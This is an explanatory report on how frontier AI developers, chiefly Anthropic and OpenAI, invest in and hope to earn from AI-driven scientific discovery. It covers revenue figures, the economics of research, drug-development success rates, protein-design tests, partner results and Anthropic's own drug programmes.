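# Why AI developers invest in scientific discovery, how they hope to earn from it, and what this does to capabilities and safety

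## What discovery capabilities are and how AI developers earn money

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies grew through chatbots, writing assistants and, above all, tools for programmers. They now also invest in systems that design molecules, prove theorems and carry out research, and some start-ups work only on these systems. Such systems need discovery capability, which is the ability to produce new knowledge that someone can check, such as a molecule, a proof, a material or an algorithm.

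A simple example of a discovery is a protein binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen spot on another protein, such as a receptor on a tumour cell. Many modern medicines work this way. An AI model proposes a sequence of amino acids, and a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments) makes the protein and measures how tightly it binds. A discovery can also be a mathematical proof. If the system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every step, usually within minutes. A third example is a faster algorithm, like the one the mathematician Volker Strassen found by hand in 1969, which multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Anyone can confirm that it works by expanding the formulas. The same method can be applied repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices, so the work needed to multiply large n-by-n matrices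 grows roughly as n to the power 2.81 rather than n cubed.

In each case a test outside the model shows whether the result is right. By contrast, a chatbot's summary or an advertising image succeeds if people like it, and even a flawless summary adds no new knowledge. The speed of the test also matters for training. Developers can run a proof checker millions of times to produce a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer calculates automatically. A binding test takes days or weeks, and a binder that passes may still fail as a drug. Huxiu's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, similarly contrasts the quick answers AI companies get in code and mathematics with the slower pace of medicine.

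Most of the "AI for science" that companies sell today does not make discoveries on its own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, distinguishes three kinds of system: predictive models trained on scientific data, which researchers have used for decades; assistants that search literature or analyse data; and autonomous systems that generate discoveries with little human guidance. It describes the autonomous systems as being at an early stage and reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed by experiment. On PaperArena, a test of research tasks, the best agent scored 38.8%, against 83.5% for experts with doctorates. The agent results come from 2025 models, so current systems can do at least this well.

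### Where the money comes from now

Anthropic has published the fullest accounts because it had to do so to sell shares. It filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended filing added third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, and notes that the interim statements are unaudited.

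Most of this revenue comes from usage-based pricing. Customers pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, counted in tokens (fragments of words), regardless of the result. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts this "consumption-based" revenue at $26.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of the total, with subscriptions supplying the rest. Sales are fairly concentrated. Five customers brought in about a quarter of nine-month revenue, though none exceeded 10%, and 48% of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of cloud providers, which also sell their own competing models.

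Serving those customers costs Anthropic much less than they pay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports serving costs of $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with the $16.3 billion of revenue, and estimates that at least $5.9 billion more of computing went to training, research and internal use. The strain comes from Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo puts at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Rijo also reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, with much of that growth coming within a few years.

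OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures rest on what its executives choose to release. Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that annualised revenue (the current pace multiplied up to a year) was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. The money comes from consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions with usage charges on top, advertising and commerce in the free tier, and the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. She does not say how much each brings in. She writes that API spending grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but this overstates the link, because the API charges for use and a customer whose thousand runs find nothing pays the same as one whose runs find a drug.

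Neither company has published how much of its income comes from science. In CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, Malik Ahmed Khan, an equity analyst at Morningstar, says coding is Anthropic's "best-proven use case", followed by cybersecurity and then financial and legal research. He says the company has not yet worked out how life sciences will become lucrative. Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research. The closest published figures measure usage. In September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, a periodic sample of conversations with Claude, classed 7.2% of those on Anthropic's own app as scientific tasks and 36% as coding. These figures are a year old and count conversations rather than dollars, but nothing in the 2026 accounts suggests that the order has changed.

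### Five ways a discovery can pay

If science has earned AI developers little so far, the case for investing in it depends on how it might earn money later. Developers could earn from it in five ways, which differ mainly in who loses money when the research finds nothing.

| Route | Who pays | When the money arrives | If nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and software fees | Drug companies, universities, laboratories | At once | The developer has already earned its fee |
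| Share of outcomes | A customer whose project succeeds | At agreed stages or on sales, often years later | The developer gets little or nothing |
| Ownership of the discovery | Whoever licenses or buys the product | After the developer has funded the tests | The developer bears the loss |
| Government contracts | A public agency | On the contract's schedule | The agency bears most of the loss |
| Indirect gains | Nobody directly | Varies | The reputation or the know-how may remain |

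Developers already know how to collect fees. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, earns money this way, as do the models OpenAI sells to drug companies. But fees depend on how much computing customers use, regardless of what the results are worth. Sacra reports that in one search that helped identify an unfamiliar enzyme system, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. If Anthropic had billed every token at the highest rate in Sacra's price list, $50 per million for output from the Fable 5.1 model, the search would have brought in $10,500. The real figure would be lower because most tokens in such work are cheaper input. Developers can therefore earn a lot from discovery through fees only if customers run a great many searches, most of which will fail.

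Khan, an analyst, guesses that a company like Eli Lilly would pay "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" to make its arthritis drug 2% better. Developers miss out on such sums when they charge only fees, which explains the appeal of outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays according to a result. Friar expects licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing to emerge as AI moves into drug discovery and energy, and OpenAI has floated a royalty on customers' discoveries. Such arrangements face two practical obstacles. The parties must agree on how much the model contributed to a result that also took the customer's data, chemists and trials. The customer can also usually turn to a rival model whose owner charges only fees.

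A developer that owns and runs a discovery project itself avoids disputes over credit. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, works largely this way. Huxiu reports that it has raised a further $2.1 billion and plans its first clinical trials by the end of 2026. Government contracts shift the risk to taxpayers. The main American example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that brings AI companies together with the national laboratories.

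Indirect gains, such as increases in the developer's own productivity, are the hardest to measure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* repeats Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced these figures itself. Still, a better algorithm for training models would be worth more to Anthropic than to almost anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, calls AI that improves AI the core of the business plan.

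Discovery work may also help a developer attract investors and staff and improve its public standing. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus mentions curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The offering raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters took up extra shares (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). Nobody knows how much of that sum the biology brought in, and the same newspaper attributes the company's growth to demand for Claude, particularly its coding agent. Khan expects a firm that helped find a cure to win "a ton more trust" from the public. That is plausible, but a company could defend almost any unprofitable project this way, so the argument needs support from what the company spends and gives up.

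### Why firms struggle to profit from science

All five routes face a problem of what economists call appropriability, the share of a discovery's value that the discoverer can keep. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) argues that a profit-seeking firm will fund less basic research than society would want. The results often turn out useful in fields where the firm sells nothing, and they arrive late and unpredictably. Nelson saw an exception in firms with a wide range of products, since an unexpected result is more likely to fit something they sell. A company whose one model serves programmers, lawyers and chemists is arguably an extreme example.

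In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling knowledge. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and then they have no reason to pay for it. Patents ease this problem because the owner can show the invention and still forbid others to use it. They work very well for new molecules but do not cover theorems, which anyone may use once they are published. Patent protection for algorithms is patchy, but a company can keep an algorithm secret and run it on its own machines.

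Usage-based pricing leaves Arrow's problem with the customer. The developer charges for the search, and the customer decides what to do with anything it finds. This is comfortable for developers, which partly explains why they have been slow to give it up, but it also means they have no claim on the largest rewards.

Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 article *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* gives mostly indirect reasons. A firm that gets somewhere first can build an advantage before others copy it, and practical work produces useful results as by-products. A firm also needs its own researchers to understand what others have found and to choose among the possibilities, so part of its research spending goes toward staying informed. These reasons also apply easily to an AI developer that employs biologists. Even if the biologists' own projects fail, they learn where the model goes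 wrong and what a drug company would want from it.

In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that publications by company scientists declined in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. The value that firms derived from scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. Large companies still wanted the results of science but had become less willing to do the research themselves. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer found that firms do more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when rivals' inventions do, which helps explain the decline.

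If AI developers follow this rule, they will invest most readily in discoveries they can use themselves or protect, and will leave the rest to others or pursue them for show. Stanford HAI's survey is consistent with this. Academic and government institutions produce most AI models built specifically for science, while industry dominates general-purpose models, which companies can sell to a wide range of customers.

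David Teece argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) that when an innovation is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to the owners of complementary assets such as factories, sales networks and regulatory experience. Huxiu, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, makes a similar argument about medicine. It expects large drug companies to be the big winners because they have private experimental data (including unpublished records of failures), wet labs and the means to run clinical trials, and can buy models from several AI companies at once. The argument is strongest while the models are interchangeable. A developer whose model was much better than any other at finding drugs could probably bargain for a larger share of the profit.

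### What a drug discovery is worth, and when

Most of the commercial plans lead to medicine because patents protect discoveries best there. Developing a medicine is also slow. A drug programme, meaning a project to develop one medicine, starts with the choice of a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists or biologists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. These stages are called preclinical. Tests in people follow in three phases, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the results.

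The clinical figures below come from a 2021 study by the trade association BIO with Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors, which covered programmes from 2011 to 2020. The preclinical row comes from a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010.

| Stage | What it tests | Typical length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical | Whether a molecule acts on the target and looks safe in animals | 5.5 years | about 35% |
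| Phase I | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Benefit against a placebo or existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates in the clinical rows gives 7.9%, so about one in thirteen drugs that enter trials reaches the market, after ten and a half years on average. Huxiu's estimate of ten years from early discovery to clinical results looks optimistic by comparison. Software that halved the preclinical stage would save less than three years out of sixteen. Raising the odds in Phase II would help far more, since that is where drugs most often turn out not to work. If 40% passed instead of 29%, overall success would rise from 7.9% to 10.9%, and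 a company would get about a third more medicines from the same number of first trials. Neerav Kaushal, who works on AI and molecular biology at Michigan Technological University, made a similar point when he told CBS News that what counts is "directional speed", reaching the right valley rather than just getting down the mountain faster. No AI developer has yet shown such an improvement in Phase II on a large enough scale to be conclusive.

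Because most drug programmes fail, a company that licenses one pays in instalments. It makes an upfront payment at signing, milestone payments when the project passes set stages, and royalties as a percentage of later sales. In June 2025 the British company AstraZeneca agreed to work with CSPC, a Chinese drug maker that uses AI to look for new oral medicines. Huxiu reported that the deal was worth $110 million upfront out of a possible $5.33 billion. The companies' announcement confirms these figures and divides the rest into up to $1.62 billion in development milestones and up to $3.6 billion in sales milestones. CSPC would also receive single-digit percentage royalties.

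The upfront payment is thus 2% of the headline value. If the other 98% all depended on drug approvals, and each drug had the 7.9% chance of one already in trials, the expected sum would be about $410 million. That chance is optimistic, because the work was still preclinical. Discounted at 10% a year over ten years, the sum was worth about $160 million at signing. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because not all milestones fall due at approval and many of the sales milestones also require commercial success. But it implies that the deal was worth under $300 million before royalties.

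For a small biotechnology company, such a sum can pay for years of work. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in the equivalent of CSPC's upfront payment roughly every fourteen hours. Royalties would not quickly become a large share of revenue either. A 5% royalty on a medicine selling $5 billion a year, which would make it one of the industry's larger products, yields $250 million. That is 0.3% of the $81 billion annual revenue rate that Khaleej Times reports for Anthropic at the end of October 2026. A frontier developer would need dozens of such drugs, or full ownership of several, to earn as much from medicine as it does now from programming.

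## How Anthropic sells research software and runs its own drug programmes

Anthropic entered the life sciences through its existing business of selling access to its models. On 20 October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which offered its existing general models for use in laboratories and drug companies. According to the launch announcement, *Claude for Life Sciences*, the main additions were connectors, which let Claude search other software such as PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, and Benchling, where many laboratories keep their experimental records. Anthropic also wrote instructions for routine jobs, starting with quality checks on gene-activity data from single cells, and enlisted consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture to bring the product into large companies.

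Anthropic's ambition went well beyond connectors. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who had joined a few months earlier as head of biology and life sciences, told CNBC that he wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, "in the same way that that happens today with coding" (Newsio, *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*, 2025). Drug companies were already using Claude for paperwork. Buntz's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) repeats Anthropic's example of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, which cut the time for clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The ten minutes almost certainly cover only the drafting, since nobody could check such a document that fast.

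Anthropic next bought Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up about eight months old that was building software to plan drug research, manage dealings with regulators and spot new drug opportunities. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* cites one unnamed person for the price. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but would not discuss the price, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a September 2026 Reuters report in Business Standard.

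Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, reports that Anthropic paid in stock for a company of fewer than ten people, most of them former computational biologists at Genentech, Roche's biotechnology subsidiary. The price was more than $40 million per person, but only about 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the time. Dimension, a venture capital firm that held about half of Coefficient, reported a return of 38,513%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup*. If its stake was worth $200 million, it had invested only about $500,000. Anthropic was evidently paying much more for the team than for any work it had finished.

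### Claude Science and who pays for it

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Science, an app for doing research with the models it already sells. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent (a copy of Claude that plans and acts over many steps) drafts a plan, searches scientific databases, and writes and runs the analysis code. The app links to more than 60 databases and can call specialist models built by other groups, such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. A reviewer agent then looks for wrong citations and for numbers it cannot trace to code. Each figure comes with the code and messages that produced it, so that a colleague can repeat the analysis (Anthropic, *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

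In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Kauderer-Abrams explained that the Claude Science app uses Anthropic's Fable models for physics, mathematics and materials but the weaker Opus models for biology and related chemistry, because Fable has filters against biological misuse. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives trusted institutions its strongest models under looser restrictions, according to *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site.

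Anyone on a paid Claude plan, from individual Pro subscriptions to company-wide Enterprise contracts, can use Claude Science, and academic and non-profit laboratories can buy seats at a discount. Anthropic did not announce a separate price for the app or any claim on what its users discover. It offered credits of up to $30,000 each to as many as 50 projects, or at most $1.5 million in total. Anthropic may earn nothing from heavy computing, because the app sends large jobs to the laboratory's own computers or to the customer's account with Modal, a cloud provider.

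The buyers are mostly large drug companies. In May 2026 BioPharma Dive reported that Bristol Myers Squibb, an American drug maker, would use Claude throughout its operations, with help for its software engineers and data scientists listed first. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists Genentech as a customer. Schrödinger, which sells chemistry software, uses Claude Code to write its own programs. In a customer statement on Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, it reports working up to ten times faster in some cases. So some of Anthropic's revenue from life science companies comes from helping them with ordinary coding.

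The early users Anthropic presents have mainly saved time on analysis and writing. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used to need up to two years to write a long review article. He now has about ten such articles, though he is still working with specialists to improve the agents that criticise the drafts. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, completes genetic analyses of brain tumours in about a tenth of the time they used to take, and his group checked the results independently. In neither case did Claude make a discovery on its own.

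### How far the comparison with coding holds

At the launch of Claude Science, Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial team for healthcare and life sciences, drew the same parallel with software. AI went from completing lines of code to writing whole programs, and he expects laboratory work to change in the same way. MedCity News quotes him as saying that Claude can already "run the work".

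The parallel depends on how quickly someone can find out that the model is wrong. Code, like formal proof, can be checked within seconds, which also makes it easy to train on. At a conference in May 2026, Kauderer-Abrams conceded that biology often has "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. His team instead builds training problems from data that experts agree on even though the truth is unsettled, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). A model trained this way will probably learn to match good expert judgement, which helps least on questions where experts guess badly.

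Choosing the biological target is the most expensive of these guesses. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, estimates that tools like Claude Science could cut a drug's path to approval from about twelve years to seven or eight and raise the industry's success rate from 8% to 16%. He sits on Anthropic's board, so he isn't a neutral judge, but even he told MedCity News that AI has largely not solved the problem of knowing whether a target is the right one.

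Protein design is probably the part of drug discovery closest to coding, because published software can propose and score thousands of candidates before any laboratory work. Anthropic tested Claude on this task in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026). It gave two models, Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview, a very long prompt, publicly available design tools and computing power, and asked for 30 proteins designed to bind each target. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran the tools and picked the candidates. People approved access requests, kept the machines running and sent off the orders. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

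Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. When each model worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6% and Mythos Preview 26.7%. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, but that figure is not strictly comparable because it includes two targets that Anthropic left out of the 48-hour sessions. For at least six targets, some designs bound as strongly as a medicine generally needs to.

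The count of binders is fairly reliable because outsiders measured the binding. The comparison with human designers is weaker because Anthropic took its "typical" hit rate of 10 to 15% from a public database of other groups' designs, which cover a different mix of targets. The comparison on RBX1, a protein that Adaptyv Bio had used in an open competition, is more convincing. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants, although not all the entrants had Anthropic's computing budget. None of 90 designs bound to maltose-binding protein, a large bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives binders little to attach to. Anthropic also dropped a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and spoiled the measurements. It plans further tests to confirm the hit rates.

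Using design tools made by others, Claude did in two days, without supervision, the coordination that takes a specialist days or weeks. Each 48-hour session could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $31,000 at an assumed rental of $2.50 an hour. A customer repeating the work would pay much of that to a cloud company instead of Anthropic. The laboratory tests took weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of medicine and that tight binding is only the first step towards a medicine.

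The same publication contains a chemistry example in which the comparison with coding works better. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one sample from a contract laboratory and asked it to produce the results that chemists use to check a compound's structure and purity. Claude returned both analyses within 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. This is a single routine sample, and the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum used to identify the compound. The laboratory's report took four days mainly because the sample waited its turn. Claude can remove that wait, but it saves less skilled labour than the contrast between minutes and days suggests.

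Scientists also appear to find AI's work harder to check than programmers do. *The Claude Science product guide* reports that in Anthropic's interviews with researchers in several fields, 91% wanted more AI in their work and 79% called trust and reliability the main obstacle. A programmer can check code by running it, but a biologist may need months of experiments to test a hypothesis.

Anthropic has tried to shorten that delay by doing experiments itself. SynBioBeta reported that it had opened wet labs by May 2026, and in September Kauderer-Abrams confirmed one in the San Francisco Bay Area to Reuters. He said that "some things" go much faster when Anthropic does them itself, while outside laboratories do the rest. Unnamed people told Reuters that the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with little human intervention. In August it launched the Model Hardware Standard,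 which helps AI systems operate equipment. Robots can reduce handling time and queues, but they cannot make cells grow or mice age faster. A spokesperson said that the lab is not specifically for drug discovery, which suggests that producing data and testing Claude matter at least as much to Anthropic as finding medicines there.

### What the drug developers found

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, which reports results from work with six partners. The partners' scientists did most of the laboratory work, and Anthropic wrote the account. The figures below come from summaries by TechRadar (*Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*) and 龙.

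| Partner | What Claude did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BigHat Biosciences | Helped improve two antibody fragments over about ten weeks and 1,010 tested variants | The best cancer-targeting version bound more than 10 times as tightly and stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher; the other fragment clumped more than 100 times more slowly |
| Divergence Labs | Generated about 35,000 antibody designs in a month for a food-allergy drug | Three bound IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions; 20 detached it from immune cells, and three of those beat the standard medicine in that test |
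| Generate Biomedicines | Proposed new designs for part of a cancer therapy that uses altered immune cells | One design was about 70% shorter; cells made roughly 10 times as many receptors and killed tumour cells better |
| Enveda | Reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more; manual checking time fell 89%, from over 25 hours to under three |
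| The Column Group | Assessed possible drug targets for a planned company, Pleiades | Assessments of 45 pairs of target and disease |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analysed early trial plans and estimated their chances of success | A first analysis from one prompt, in place of several days' work |

Anthropic described the research as mostly preclinical, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development*. The results for all the molecules in the table come from tests in test tubes or cells, so they can't yet show that any patient will benefit.

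BigHat's gains look large because they are measured against the original fragments, which any such project sets out to improve. The comparison doesn't show how far BigHat, which already combined AI with an automated laboratory, would have got without Claude. 龙 reports that Claude and the researchers reanalysed the raw data partway through and changed both their measures and their experimental plan. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the final figures harder to read as a test of Claude. Divergence's successes amount to fewer than one in a thousand of its designs, although the true hit rate is higher if the laboratory tested only some of them. The planned drug needs both to bind IgE and to pull it off immune cells, and so far separate designs do these two things.

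Enveda's result is the easiest to turn into a business now. A human can check each flagged problem against the document, much as a programmer checks a failed test, and a company will pay at once to save its chemists 22 hours. Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. If the seven extra problems Claude flagged are real, the human reviewers missed them, so nobody knows how many problems the documents contained or how many Claude missed.

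### Mithril and the first programmes of its own

In the same October announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) and NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic* both report that the deal closed in July and that Anthropic made it public on 27 October. Mithril's programmes became the first in Anthropic's drug pipeline, and Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, joined Anthropic to lead the wider effort.

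Anthropic calls Mithril a "one-person company". Tranbarger was the only full-time employee, but he used part-time scientific consultants and 11 outside laboratories, which made antibodies, tested them on cells and ran the mouse studies. Claude organised the contracts, shipments and data. In one week the team chose as an example, Claude summarised a 341-page production report on 113 antibody constructs in under eight minutes, according to Infobae. It then took four minutes to review a plan for testing 89 of them, after a team member had rejected an earlier recommendation.

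The main programme targets a muscular dystrophy that begins at birth or in infancy. Mutations in the gene LAMA2 damage a protein that links muscle fibres to the surrounding tissue, which weakens the muscles. Mithril designed bispecific antibodies, which bind two different molecules at once, to replace that link. Anthropic says the project went from idea to promising results in mice in less than 18 months.

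Those results come from eleven mice. At about six weeks of age, the seven that received one antibody format had nearly twice the grip strength and peak triceps force of the four that received a control solution. The researchers assigned treatment by litter rather than at random. Mice from one litter share parents and early care, so the number of independent comparisons is closer to the number of litters than to eleven. The researchers also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the controls, and the colony moved in between. Either the delay or the move could have changed the measurements. The technical report, which has not yet been peer reviewed, therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from the drug, but an effect this large justifies a larger, randomised study.

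Infobae also reports that the team reviewed six of Claude's mistakes. A person was supposed to check each message, but at least three of the mistakes reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. In one email Claude asked for less material per tube than the experiment needed, and someone caught the mistake before the laboratory began filling the tubes. Two errors in production data went unnoticed for more than four days. An employee who runs many programmes through Claude has less time to read each email, so the programmes may need fewer staff partly because people check Claude's work less carefully.

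Anthropic expects one of Mithril's candidates could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. At the industry's average pace, it would reach patients around 2039 if it were among the roughly one in thirteen that succeed. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller and can go faster.

### A disputed discovery

Anthropic has also claimed a discovery in basic biology. On 23 September 2026 it said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. This was the search that took about 950 Claude agents 21 hours. A group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to a September article in the New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

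If the group is right about its four years of work, Claude did not find the system first. Whether Claude found it independently is harder to settle from outside, because that depends on what the model had seen and what the agents could look up. The Copenhagen claim alone does not establish that anything the group typed into Claude reached the later search, but it does show why a scientist might hesitate to give unpublished work to a company that also makes discoveries.

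A month later Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude". Turner reproduces the passage. Its example is a "molecular machine" that might become a gene-editing tool, presumably the same enzyme system. The claim in the prospectus is stronger than the one in the September announcement, which said only that Claude had "helped".

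### Promises to investors and the risk to customers

In its prospectus, Anthropic talks of curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease, a far more ambitious goal than work on enzymes. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had already written in August that curing most human disease might be possible in "~5-10 years", CBS News reports. Wired reported that the prospectus also warns investors of the company's inexperience with physical experiments. The Morningstar analyst who considers the route to profit unsolved was speaking after the share sale, when the promise of cures was already public.

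People in the drug industry are more cautious about the timing. Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, a customer and partner of Anthropic, told MedCity News that "we don't want to get over our skis" and pointed to talk of curing cancer in our lifetime. A machine-learning practitioner interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* argues that the industry rarely lacks interesting early ideas and that most of its problems arise in clinical testing. His employer works close to that stage, which gives him reason to stress it. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that a better molecule does not speed up recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals or satisfying unclear rules. Trials might become a formality if AI could design drugs that were almost certain to work, but that would require knowing which targets matter in people, which Narasimhan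 calls a largely unsolved problem.

Anthropic gives two reasons for running its own programmes on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The work fits its mission, and its staff learn first-hand where Claude fails, which helps them build better models and tools for everyone else. The second reason is commercially stronger, because even if Mithril's drugs fail, Anthropic can still sell what it learns about coordinating 11 laboratories to every drug company that uses Claude.

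The mission also has some legal weight. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That gives them room to fund work with a poor expected return. However, the purpose stated in the Anthropic prospectus is the responsible development of AI, and curing disease is at most one way of serving it. In the passage that Turner quotes, the company concedes that cultivating AI's wider benefits and guarding against its harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

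Drugs for rare diseases can still be profitable. Zolgensma, a Novartis gene therapy for another inherited muscle-wasting disease, went on sale in the United States in 2019 at $2.1 million per patient. If Mithril's antibodies work, Anthropic may own something valuable, and its choice of neglected diseases will look less charitable.

That prospect worries some customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* suggests that Anthropic may come to compete with the companies that buy its software. Two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters that drug makers may also fear it will learn from their programmes, even though it walls off their data. Kauderer-Abrams replied that "we're not competing with pharma and biotech companies", and said that Anthropic is not running clinical trials for now, partly because of such concerns.

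The boundary is easy to keep while Mithril's candidates are still being tested in mice. If one is ready for patients in late 2028, Anthropic will have to hand it to a drug company, find someone else to run the trials, or run them itself and compete with its customers, as they fear.

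## How OpenAI sells research models and proposed a share of customers' discoveries

Anthropic's drug programmes made some customers fear that their software supplier would become a rival. OpenAI has worked mainly through other companies' research, but it raised a related fear in January 2026, when its finance chief suggested it might take a share of customers' discoveries.

OpenAI worked with drug companies before it had a science division. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) lists a 2024 collaboration with Eli Lilly on antimicrobials and a deal with Sanofi and the start-up Formation Bio on drug-development tools. OpenAI also trained a small protein model with Retro Biosciences, a longevity start-up in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally invested. The model redesigned two of the four Yamanaka factors, proteins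 that turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) reports that markers of this change rose more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins, but this was in cells in a dish and is a long way from a treatment.

The division, OpenAI for Science, followed in 2025 under Kevin Weil, previously the company's chief product officer. Its stated aim is to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), the record of a talk Weil gave with Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Spears described using a model to study how a burning wave spreads from hot nuclear fuel into cold fuel. The model's first answer was noise, and in a later one everything blew up. After a long exchange, they reached a useful estimate in a few hours, which he would have expected to take months.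 The model's output described the estimate as a toy, and Spears would use it only as a starting point for the laboratory's expensive simulations.

The account is believable, but it comes from the seller's invited guest, and the saving depended on a physicist who could see that the early answers were wrong. It does little to support the fivefold ambition. By the industry averages given earlier, even software that eliminated all the time spent before trials would make developing a medicine only about one and a half times as fast.

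### GPT-Rosalind and what it costs

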